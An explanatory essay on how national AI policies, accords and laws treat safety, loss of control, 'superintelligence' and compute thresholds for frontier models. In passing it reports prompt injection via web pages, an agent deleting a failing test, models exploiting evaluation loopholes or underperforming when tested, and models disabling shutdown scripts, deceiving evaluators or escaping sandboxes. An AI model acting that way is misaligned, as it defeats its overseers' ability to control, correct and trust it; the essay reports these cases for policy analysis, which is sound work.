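# Safety provisions for advanced and superintelligent AI in national AI policies

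## What is a safety provision in a national AI policy?

A safety provision is a passage in a policy, law or accord that calls for AI systems to avoid causing harm. Many governments have published a national AI policy or strategy that explains what they want from AI and what they plan to do about it. These documents usually include a sentence about safety alongside plans for skills, data centres and public services. A typical, invented example is "AI systems shall be safe and reliable and shall not cause unintended harm".

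Few people would object to that sentence, but whether it requires anyone to do anything depends first on the kind of document it appears in.

### Whom each kind of document binds

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| National policy or strategy | A government or ministry | Nobody outside government; ministries follow it as far as their leaders insist |
| Statute | A legislature | Every person and company within its terms, with courts or regulators to enforce it |
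| Executive order | A president or other head of the executive | Government departments and agencies; companies only indirectly, for instance through public contracts |
| Voluntary accord | Companies, governments or both | The signatories, and only through politics and reputation |
| Technical standard | A recognised standards body | Nobody, until a law, a regulator or a contract refers to it |

A company can ignore the example sentence in a strategy without breaking the law, but if the same sentence were in a statute, a judge would have to decide what "safe" means. Even with the verb "shall", a sentence in a strategy only expresses a wish. Technical standards often look stricter than laws because they have numbered requirements and test methods, but a manufacturer can ignore a standard until an authority or a large customer requires compliance.

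Agreements between governments can also be binding or non-binding. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopts Decisions, which legally bind every member that did not abstain, and Recommendations, which bind none. Its main text on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), is therefore not legally binding, but governments that adhere to it make a "political commitment" and are expected to do their best to follow it.

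Much of what companies do about AI risk is voluntary too. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks for their most capable models during 2025. They found that most risk management initiatives remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn some practices into law.

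### Where the wording comes from

The stock phrases in national policies come largely from three international texts, of which the OECD's is the oldest. Ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and the leaders of the G20 group of large economies welcomed principles drawn from it the following month. The fourth of its five principles is headed "Robustness, security and safety". In the current version, AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle". In normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions, they should "function appropriately" and pose no "unreasonable" safety or security risks. The principle rules out only "unreasonable" risks, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

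The OECD has revised its AI principles twice. In November 2023 it rewrote the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that it covers generative AI. A broader revision followed on 3 May 2024. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation, it added to the safety principle a call for mechanisms that let people override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing "undue harm" or behaves in undesired ways. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* reports that 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, had endorsed the principles by the time of that revision.

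UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) on 23 November 2021. Paragraph 27 defines safety risks as "unwanted harms" and security risks as "vulnerabilities to attack". It calls for the prevention and elimination of both, which is a stricter standard than the OECD's avoidance of unreasonable risk. It doesn't assign this task to anyone, though other paragraphs address member states and everyone with a part in a system's life cycle. Member states apply the whole text "on a voluntary basis", so the strong wording probably places little burden on them.

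The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to the third text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), at a summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. New Zealand joined a year later. The declaration states a general aim that AI should be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", but its particular concern is the "frontier", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. It describes risks from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control" of these models, and the potential for serious, even catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional". It gives their developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety but sets no penalty for failing to meet it.

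National drafters have borrowed freely from this shared wording. The OECD says that the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use its definition of an AI system in their rules or guidance. The duties imposed still differ, however. Global Trade Alert, which monitors government measures that affect trade, compared the national rules that implement the OECD's safety principle and found requirements ranging from testing, system safety, data security and licensing to outright prohibition. The details differ even between jurisdictions that chose the same requirement.

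### Safe, secure, reliable, robust

Engineers distinguish between safety, security, reliability and robustness, though the terms can sound like synonyms in a policy document. Safety is the extent to which the risk of harm from a system is acceptably low. Security is how well the system resists attack. Reliability is how consistently it does what its users require, under stated conditions and for a stated time. Robustness is how well it keeps working when inputs or conditions differ from those its makers built it for.

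A provision for "safe and reliable" systems makes two demands that can conflict. A hospital program that calculates drug doses is reliable if it applies its formula without error for a year, but it is also dangerous if the formula is wrong for children. A more cautious version might refuse to answer whenever anything looked odd, and be so unreliable that nurses stopped using it. Robustness matters when a nurse types a weight in pounds instead of kilograms, and security matters when someone tampers with the patient records that the program reads.

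Reliability means very little without the stated conditions and the stated time, which are easy to drop from the definition. Take an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. Suppose that it gets each step right 99% of the time, that errors at different steps are independent, and that one error ruins the task. It will finish a 50-step task with probability 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 61%, and a 200-step task about 13% of the time. The agent can therefore be 99% reliable at each step and still be useless to a customer who needs it for long tasks.

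### Unintended harm and misuse

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, as when a criminal has a model write blackmail letters. Unintended harm is harm that neither the developer nor the user meant to cause, as when a patient falls ill after following a chatbot's misleading medical advice. Bengio and colleagues classify misuse as malicious use and unintended harm as malfunctions. Besides physical harm, malfunctions can cause psychological harm, lost reputation, legal liability and financial loss, according to a summary of their report by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

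The line between the two is not always clear. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page so that an AI agent reading the page will follow them. The agent's developer and user mean no harm, but the attacker does, so the case belongs with misuse and security. The OECD text also has a category of "unintentional misuse", which presumably covers people who use a system wrongly in good faith.

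AI can also cause harm without malfunctioning or being misused. Bengio and colleagues put effects on labour markets and human autonomy under a third heading, systemic risks. They cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. A patient could therefore be harmed when the software is offline. Read literally, a ban on unintended harm would cover this too, though probably few drafters have had it in mind.

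### How unintended harm arises

A system can do exactly what its makers specified even though they specified the wrong thing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, therefore distinguishes verification from validation. Verification establishes whether a system meets its specification, the definition of the behaviour its makers want. Validation establishes whether the specification and the finished system meet the needs of users, developers or society. A chatbot whose specification rewards pleasing the user can pass verification and fail validation. The agenda records suicides and other incidents among psychologically vulnerable people in which language models played a part, sometimes by supporting harmful beliefs and plans. It places research on models that flatter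 users under specification and validation.

Other failures appear when a system meets conditions unlike those of its training. A model that learned to recognise pedestrians from daylight photographs may miss them at dusk. Testing can miss these failures. Casper and Mindermann report consistent gaps between agents' performance on benchmarks (standardised tests) and their reliability on real tasks. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release.

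Two systems can also do damage together even when each works properly. Suppose two rival shops each use a pricing agent that always undercuts the other shop by 1%. After 200 rounds the price has fallen by 87% and both shops are in trouble, though an inspector who tested either agent alone would find nothing wrong. The Singapore agenda includes "multi-agent stability" among its ten principles for managing agents, but Casper and Mindermann class practices for multi-agent systems as ongoing research.

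Finally, an agent may reach its goal in ways nobody authorised, because people who set a goal rarely list every forbidden method. An agent told to make a failing software test pass might delete the test instead of repairing the program. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to exploit loopholes in evaluations, which is much the same behaviour in a laboratory. The phrase "unintended issues of control" in the Bletchley Declaration seems to refer to this kind of failure, since the governments tied it to "alignment with human intent".

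Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a legal digest of the report by Bengio and colleagues, notes that AI agents act autonomously, so people have less chance to step in before a failure does damage. The digest also reports that no combination of current methods eliminates failures entirely. If so, no developer of a general-purpose system can honestly promise that it "shall not cause unintended harm", and the OECD's standard of "unreasonable" risk is more realistic.

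### Six questions for any provision

Before a provision can bind anyone, its drafters have to settle six questions.

1. Which systems does it cover?
2. Which harms count, and how much risk of them is too much?
3. Who must act?
4. What must they do?
5. What would prove that they have done it?
6. What happens if they have not?

The answers can be spread across several sentences or documents. A statute can leave how compliance is proved to a technical standard and put the penalty in another chapter. But the answers must appear somewhere, and the example sentence, "AI systems shall be safe and reliable and shall not cause unintended harm", gives hardly any of them.

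The sentence doesn't define "AI systems", though it seems to answer the first question by covering all of them. Borrowing a definition may not help. UNESCO declined to fix a single definition because it would have to change with the technology. The OECD's definition includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That covers both a spam filter and the most capable model in the world, and a duty that suited both would have to be very light.

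The sentence partly defines which harms count. "Unintended" covers harm from the chatbot's bad medical advice but not from the blackmailer. It is still unclear whether a wasted afternoon counts as well as a death, whether the doctors' fading skills count, and what level of risk is tolerable.

The subject of the sentence is "AI systems", which can't be fined, so it leaves open who must act. An agent may involve a developer, a company that deploys it, a cloud provider and many open-source contributors, and Casper and Mindermann conclude that none of them alone can ensure its reliability. UNESCO wants states to make sure that they can always attribute responsibility to a person or an existing legal entity.

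The sentence also prescribes a result, to "be safe", but no specific action, such as testing a system, reporting an accident or fitting an off switch. This can be reasonable, because a rule that prescribes this year's test may protect nobody in three years. The OECD itself advises governments to adopt outcome-based approaches because they leave room for different means. But a duty to achieve a result works only if someone can establish whether the result was achieved and penalize failure, and the sentence provides for neither.

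For comparison, another invented provision might read, "Before a company offers a medical chatbot to the public, an accredited laboratory must show that fewer than one answer in 10,000 would endanger a patient, and the company must file the results. The regulator may fine a company that fails to do so and order it to withdraw the chatbot." This provision covers only a small part of the field, and one in 10,000 may be the wrong number, but a company could breach it and a regulator could prove the breach.

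## What do national policies say about advanced and superintelligent AI?

Many national AI policies state a general safety principle and apply it to every AI system. Some also single out the most capable systems, usually as "advanced AI" or "frontier" models, or warn about loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. A few official texts use the word "superintelligence", which researchers reserve for AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work.

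The United States government has used the word in official policy since September 2026, but as its name for all AI, including spam filters.

### American policy on frontier models

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025 with a long list of tasks for federal agencies. The plan called for research on how to interpret and control AI systems and for government testing of frontier models for national security risks, but neither task imposed a duty on developers.

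Eight months later, on 20 March 2026, the White House (2026) released its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a set of recommendations to Congress under seven headings that range from child protection to job training. One recommendation deals with the most capable systems. Under it, Congress would ensure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand "frontier AI model capabilities" and any security concerns they raise, and that the agencies plan how to mitigate those concerns. The agencies could then warn the president about a dangerous model, but the recommendation would not authorize them to keep it off the market.

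The framework doesn't mention superintelligence, loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. It also lacks the usual sentence about safe and reliable systems. It advises Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body" for AI and to stop the states from regulating AI development. In July 2026 it was still a proposal.

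### "Super Intelligence" as a new name for AI

On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States should replace the term "artificial intelligence" because the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. A week later he signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents wherever the law allows.

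The order justifies the name change by citing the power of frontier systems, which "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* instead attributes the new name to a wish to improve public opinion of AI, and cites a poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails.

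Whatever the motive, the order's definition of "Super Intelligence" undermines the justification. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reports that the term means whatever federal law already calls "artificial intelligence", which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. MeriTalk notes that the White House has already used the new term to describe America.gov, a website where people can ask about government services and may later be able to renew their passports. The term therefore doesn't single out superintelligent systems, and a federal policy promising "safe Super Intelligence" would promise no more than safe AI.

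The order's legal effect is small for now. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm briefing, points out that the order changes no statute, imposes no obligations on private parties and sets no penalties. The order gave the president's science and technology assistant 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a statutory definition of "Super Intelligence". Only Congress can adopt a statutory definition, and the order does not specify whether the proposal will be made public.

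### The White House Accord

On the day of the order, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its subtitle, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is the better guide to its content, because the commitments are about companies that train and deploy "frontier models". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text at length. Each company promises four layers of control:

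1. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (how closely their behaviour follows their developer's intentions) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It will also ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team will check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
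3. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from the internal team and the outside auditors, and will see that the company acts on them.

The clause about hacking is unusually specific for a safety provision. It commits signatories to preventing one kind of unintended harm altogether, which is probably more than any of them can do with current methods.

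The Accord is much vaguer about proof. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. Two companies could therefore pass audits of very different difficulty. The Accord also doesn't set a level of acceptable risk or a consequence for breaking a promise. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and the signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. According to Arnold & Porter, voluntary commitments can meanwhile gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed.

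Since then, the news has been more about personnel and terminology than about duties. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Arnold & Porter report that four days later Trump posted that the White House considers people who still say "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". In late November, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik's *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026), he wrote that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, would soon make the term "Super Intelligence" mandatory. That social media post is not itself a rule.

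Some members of Congress use "superintelligence" in a sense closer to the one researchers use. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced companion bills that would ban it. Both bills were in committee after the November elections, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*. A bill in committee is a proposal by its sponsors, not national policy.

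### China: loss of control

Chinese policy discusses how people might lose control of AI at greater length than American policy does. The main text is *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which TC260, a national standards committee for cybersecurity, issued on 14 September 2026. According to the official release notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), China's cyberspace regulator guided the work. The framework is guidance, not a statute. The committee published the first version in 2024 and version 2.0 in 2025. Version 3.0 replaces version 2.0 but keeps its basic plan of classifying risks and then matching them with technical and administrative measures.

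The preface to version 3.0 of the framework warns that AI has begun to accelerate its own progress through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and that humans might be unable to foresee or control the speed and direction of that progress. One of the framework's five principles is "Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control", which ends with the aim of always keeping AI under human control. The framework also calls for research on shared norms for catastrophic risks.

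The framework then describes what a loss of control might look like. A model may break rules to finish a task, obtain system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. TC260 cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, and of models that deliberately performed worse after detecting a test. In other reported cases, models trying to improve their test scores broke out of isolated environments and entered real external systems.

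None of these passages uses a term for superintelligence. Such a term is unnecessary because an inspector can check whether a system disabled its shutdown script without deciding how intelligent the system is.

In May 2026, China's cyberspace regulator, economic planning agency and industry ministry jointly issued a separate policy on AI agents, which lists "operational loss of control" among the security risks. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, developers must improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, while users keep the final say over decisions. China has also started to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Unlike TC260's framework, it will bind developers if it takes effect.

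Officials use much the same language in public. On 15 September a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control" and said that China wanted AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). "Controllable" adds a requirement to the other two, because a system could work safely and reliably for years and still leave its operators unable to stop it when it failed.

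CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, however, reports that Chinese policymakers mostly see AI as powerful but governable. State media have attacked American proposals to slow AI development, and one China Daily editorial called them a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance.

### One dialogue with two names

After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, their governments announced regular talks on AI. The American name for the talks is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*), while the Chinese statement of 26 September called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, September 2026, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*). The United States also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

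Under the American definition, the two names mean the same thing, although one sounds like it refers to a hypothetical future system and the other to the whole technology. The American title therefore doesn't show that the governments have agreed to negotiate about superintelligence. An observer would need to see the agenda to know whether they will.

### The United Kingdom, India, Japan, Australia and Morocco

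The British government wrote about AGI unusually early. In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, it said it took seriously the long-term risk of AGI that isn't aligned with human aims. It later hosted the Bletchley summit and set up a government institute to test frontier models.

India's AI Governance Guidelines (November 2025) make safety one of seven general principles and list loss of control among the risks of AI. Japan's first AI Basic Plan (December 2025) centers on trustworthy AI in general. Australia's National AI Plan (December 2025) relies mostly on existing laws but includes a new AI Safety Institute.

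*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) concludes that Morocco, which builds no frontier models, has gone further than any other African country in emphasising the risks of advanced AI, both in its policy framework and in public statements. The paper doesn't quote the Moroccan wording, so it is unclear whether Morocco has named superintelligence, AGI or something milder. The status of the policy is also unclear. A survey of strategies up to the end of 2025 lists Morocco's as still in progress, whereas Iluobe and Selvan used documents that were public by mid-2026. Morocco may have published its strategy in between, or the two studies may have counted different documents.

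### What two content analyses count

That survey is Faveri and Bhasin's *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026). They searched 205 countries and territories, found 95 with a published national AI strategy, and analysed 74 national strategies they could obtain in English, plus three regional ones. They first read the strategies to list recurring goals, approaches and principles, then reread them all and coded each item as 1 if the strategy contained it and 0 if it didn't.

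The strategies are very similar in their broad aims. Support for national AI research appears in 71 of the 74, and the ethical use of AI in 68. Human rights appear as a goal in only 23, and national security in 15. The list has several items for safety, including "Ensure Safety and Security", "Safe and Responsible AI" and "Mentions Reliability of AI". Mentions of reliability rose after 2020. The list has no item for frontier models, AGI, superintelligence or loss of control.

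The study therefore can't show how many governments have named superintelligence. Even if it had included an item for the word, the count might have been low because, by the study's yearly totals, 51 of the 74 strategies came out before the end of 2022, when few ministries had any practical reason to think about frontier models. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that future versions add AI safety frameworks to the list.

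Iluobe and Selvan looked at fewer countries and asked more about risk. They read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from ten African states and the African Union, dated between 2023 and 2026. They also read the national strategies of thirteen countries (their introduction says twelve) and the African Union's strategy. They rated each strategy on tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety and how detailed its institutional arrangements were.

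They also distinguished two kinds of safety. "Proximate" safety concerns harms from existing systems, such as disinformation, surveillance and biased algorithms. "Structural" safety concerns longer-term dangers, including concentrated power, weakened human oversight and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare.

All fourteen strategies scored "High" on development. On safety, Nigeria and Morocco scored "High", five others "Med-High", South Africa "Medium" and six "Low". The risks the strategies discussed were overwhelmingly proximate, and Iluobe and Selvan found little sustained attention to more capable frontier systems.

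These ratings are useful for broad comparison but imprecise. A "High" for safety can reflect careful treatment of data privacy or concern about advanced AI. Nigeria's strategy, for example, earned its rating partly with a formal framework for assessing risk. The measure of institutional detail barely separates the countries, since thirteen of the fourteen strategies received the same grade. Ratings also depend on which text is assessed. Ethiopia's strategy scored "Med-High" on safety, while its leaders' speeches scored "Low".

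### What the words cannot show

Neither study measures what governments do in practice. Faveri and Bhasin give a strategy with one sentence on safety the same score of 1 as a strategy with a chapter on it, and the score doesn't show whether a country has hired any inspectors. Iluobe and Selvan say that they analysed how governments present AI in public, and they suspect that the safety language in strategies exceeds the capacity of institutions to carry it out. A country with competent regulators but an unimpressive strategy could also be rated too low.

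Counting uses of the word "superintelligence" would also be misleading. A search for the word would find it everywhere in United States federal documents from 2027, including texts about passport renewals as well as frontier models, but would miss the Chinese passages on models that resist shutdown. To learn which governments are thinking about superintelligent systems, researchers have to examine how the documents use their terms.

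The table sorts the main texts by the systems or dangers they actually address.

| Group | Text and date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| General safety principle | Most of the African strategies in Iluobe and Selvan's sample | National strategies |
| General safety principle | Japan's AI Basic Plan, December 2025 | Government plan |
| Advanced AI or loss of control | UK National AI Strategy, September 2021 | Government strategy |
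| Advanced AI or loss of control | US National Policy Framework, March 2026 | Recommendations to Congress |
| Advanced AI or loss of control | China's policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Policy of three government bodies |
| Advanced AI or loss of control | China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Guidance from a standards committee |
| Advanced AI or loss of control | White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Voluntary accord |
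| Superintelligence | The Sanders and Casar bills, 2026 | Bills in committee |

The American executive order contains the word "Super Intelligence" and covers all AI, but it regulates vocabulary and has no safety provision. Of the texts in the table, only the two bills address superintelligence in roughly the research sense, and neither is in force.

### Should a policy name superintelligence?

The best argument for naming superintelligence early is that general safety principles may depend on correcting problems after they occur. If a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice, the regulator can withdraw the chatbot and the developer can repair it, so a rule that takes effect after the first injuries still does some good. If people could no longer stop a system, they might be unable to repair it. A government that takes this possibility seriously would want to act before such a system existed,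 and would need to state that in its policy.

Another argument is that officials tend to work on the subjects their strategy covers. If a ministry has four people responsible for AI and a five-year strategy that mentions only skills, data centres and disinformation, none of them has a reason to attend a meeting on loss of control, and the subject may have to wait for the next strategy. Iluobe and Selvan make the related point that decisions about infrastructure and standards are hard to reverse, so a government that postpones dealing with longer-term risks may have fewer choices later.

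Governments have urgent problems that don't involve superintelligence. Iluobe and Selvan observe that disinformation and privacy violations have identifiable victims and fit familiar kinds of regulation, while longer-term risks are harder to turn into concrete measures. A ministry with four people may reasonably think it can do more about deepfakes than about superintelligence. Iluobe and Selvan reject the idea that safety is a luxury for later, but their argument is strongest for existing harms and dependence on foreign technology, and weaker as a case for a small ministry to spend its time on superintelligence.

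The word "superintelligence" is another difficulty, and the American order has made it worse. A country that now signs a joint statement with Washington on "Super Intelligence" can't be sure what the statement covers. Drafters may also make superintelligence the threshold for serious duties. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 did not need to be superintelligent to do it. Under a law with that threshold, OpenAI would have had no special duty to prevent the break-in.

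On balance, a drafter would do better to name loss of control than superintelligence. A provision on loss of control can apply to both existing systems and much more capable ones, and it lets an inspector look for particular conduct, such as interference with a shutdown command. The same policy can give superintelligence a smaller place, as a subject that a named office must review every year or two. This would give the four officials a reason to attend the meeting without making any company's duties depend on a word whose meaning is unsettled.

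## Which systems count as advanced AI?

A law that puts special duties on advanced AI needs a test of which systems are advanced. The test can be based on the amount of computation used to train a model, the model's capabilities, the size of its developer or its number of users, or an authority can designate models individually. The European Union, California, New York and South Korea all start with training computation and add at least one other criterion.

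Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that even the meaning of "frontier" still depends partly on developers' own criteria, which makes their safety claims hard to compare. A legal test has some value for that reason alone, even if it is crude.

### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two common ways to estimate the total.

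One works from the design of the model. For many large language models the estimate is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the words and pieces of words that it processes in training). For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training software works out how to correct it.

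Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that Austria's regulator put a similar model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, at about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many developers now build models that use only some of their parameters for each token. A model with a trillion parameters, two and a half times as many as the dense model, that used 50 billion of them per token would need 4.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for the same text, an eighth as much as the dense model.

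The other method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reached. At 40% utilisation, 16,000 chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, the Commission's figure for Nvidia's H100, would need about 66 days to reach 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. An inspector who knew how many chips a developer had, and for how long, could therefore roughly check the developer's figure.

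### The thresholds in force

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission's non-binding guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. But a speech transcription model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP isn't general-purpose if transcription is all it does well, and a model below the threshold can qualify if it is unusually versatile.

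The European Commission's *Article 51* (official text as of 27 July 2026) presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and classes it as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The developer then has stricter duties and must assess and reduce that risk.

A developer can contest the presumption, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It may argue that the model is much less capable than its compute suggests. It can't cite the model's safeguards as grounds, because in the Commission's view a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk.

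California's SB 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, sets the threshold ten times higher. The law defines a "frontier model" as a general, adaptable model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> "integer or floating-point operations", according to a briefing by the law firm Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that the law covers any developer that "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, so it can apply to a company before training finishes.

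New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in computing costs. Later amendments brought the act close to California's law, with the same compute threshold and the same revenue test for large developers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, which Mondaq published in April 2026.

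South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The science ministry has also described conditions on how advanced the technology is and how serious its effects could be, which a system would have to meet as well as the threshold.

| Law | Applies from | Compute line | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
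| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, as a presumption | Capability; designation by the Commission |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 10<sup>26</sup> integer or floating-point operations | Revenue above $500 million for most duties |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Revenue above $500 million |
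| South Korea's AI Basic Act and decree | January 2026 | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | State of the technology; seriousness of its effects |

The 400-billion-parameter model is therefore subject to the EU's strictest rules for models, while in California it isn't a frontier model at all.

### Does later training count?

Suppose the developer now trains the same model with reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts at tasks and adjusts the model to score better. This takes another 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, bringing the total to 1.06 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

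The later training doesn't change the model's status in the EU, because the model was already above the threshold. In California the later training counts, because the definition that Orrick summarises includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Otherwise, a developer could have stopped its original run at 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, used any amount of compute for reinforcement learning, and remained outside the law's scope. The Korean threshold applies to cumulative compute, which suggests that later training counts there too.

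The European Commission has gone into much more detail than California. It generally expects developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. That includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, meaning training examples that another model wrote. If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100. But it may leave out compute used for safety tests, failed experiments, separate models that only score the main model's answers, or synthetic data that anyone can download.

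This difference could determine whether a model counts as a frontier model. For example, a developer might use 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for training and 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> to generate private training data. The total is 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> by the Commission's method. California's definition has no explicit rule for synthetic data, so the developer could argue that its total is 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> and that it has no frontier model.

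California counts both integer and floating-point operations towards its threshold. The EU definition, quoted in a legal analysis by Pinsent Masons, covers only operations "involving floating-point numbers". A model trained largely in integer arithmetic might therefore meet California's threshold but not the EU's. The gap looks minor for now because the Commission could still designate the model.

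All these totals are estimates. The Commission accepts a figure if the developer's best judgement is that it is accurate to within 30%. With that margin, the true total behind an estimate of 1.06 × 10<sup>26</sup> could be anywhere from about 7.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup>. A developer that wanted to avoid the Californian law would therefore have some room to choose its assumptions.

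According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's obligations only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, a third is 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Another company could download that model and train it with a further 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, an amount equal to the EU's systemic-risk threshold, without becoming a provider.

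### The case against compute

Regulators care about what a model can do, which training compute measures only indirectly. Developers keep finding better algorithms that produce the same capability with less compute. If efficiency doubled every year, matching the 400-billion-parameter model would take only 4.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP after three years, less than half of the EU threshold. Digital Magazin likewise argues that an efficient model below the threshold may be more dangerous than an inefficient one just above it.

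Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found in September 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released about six months earlier. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI gained more from extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model than it would have from a larger initial training run. If so, a training-compute threshold set between the two models' totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, the more capable model.

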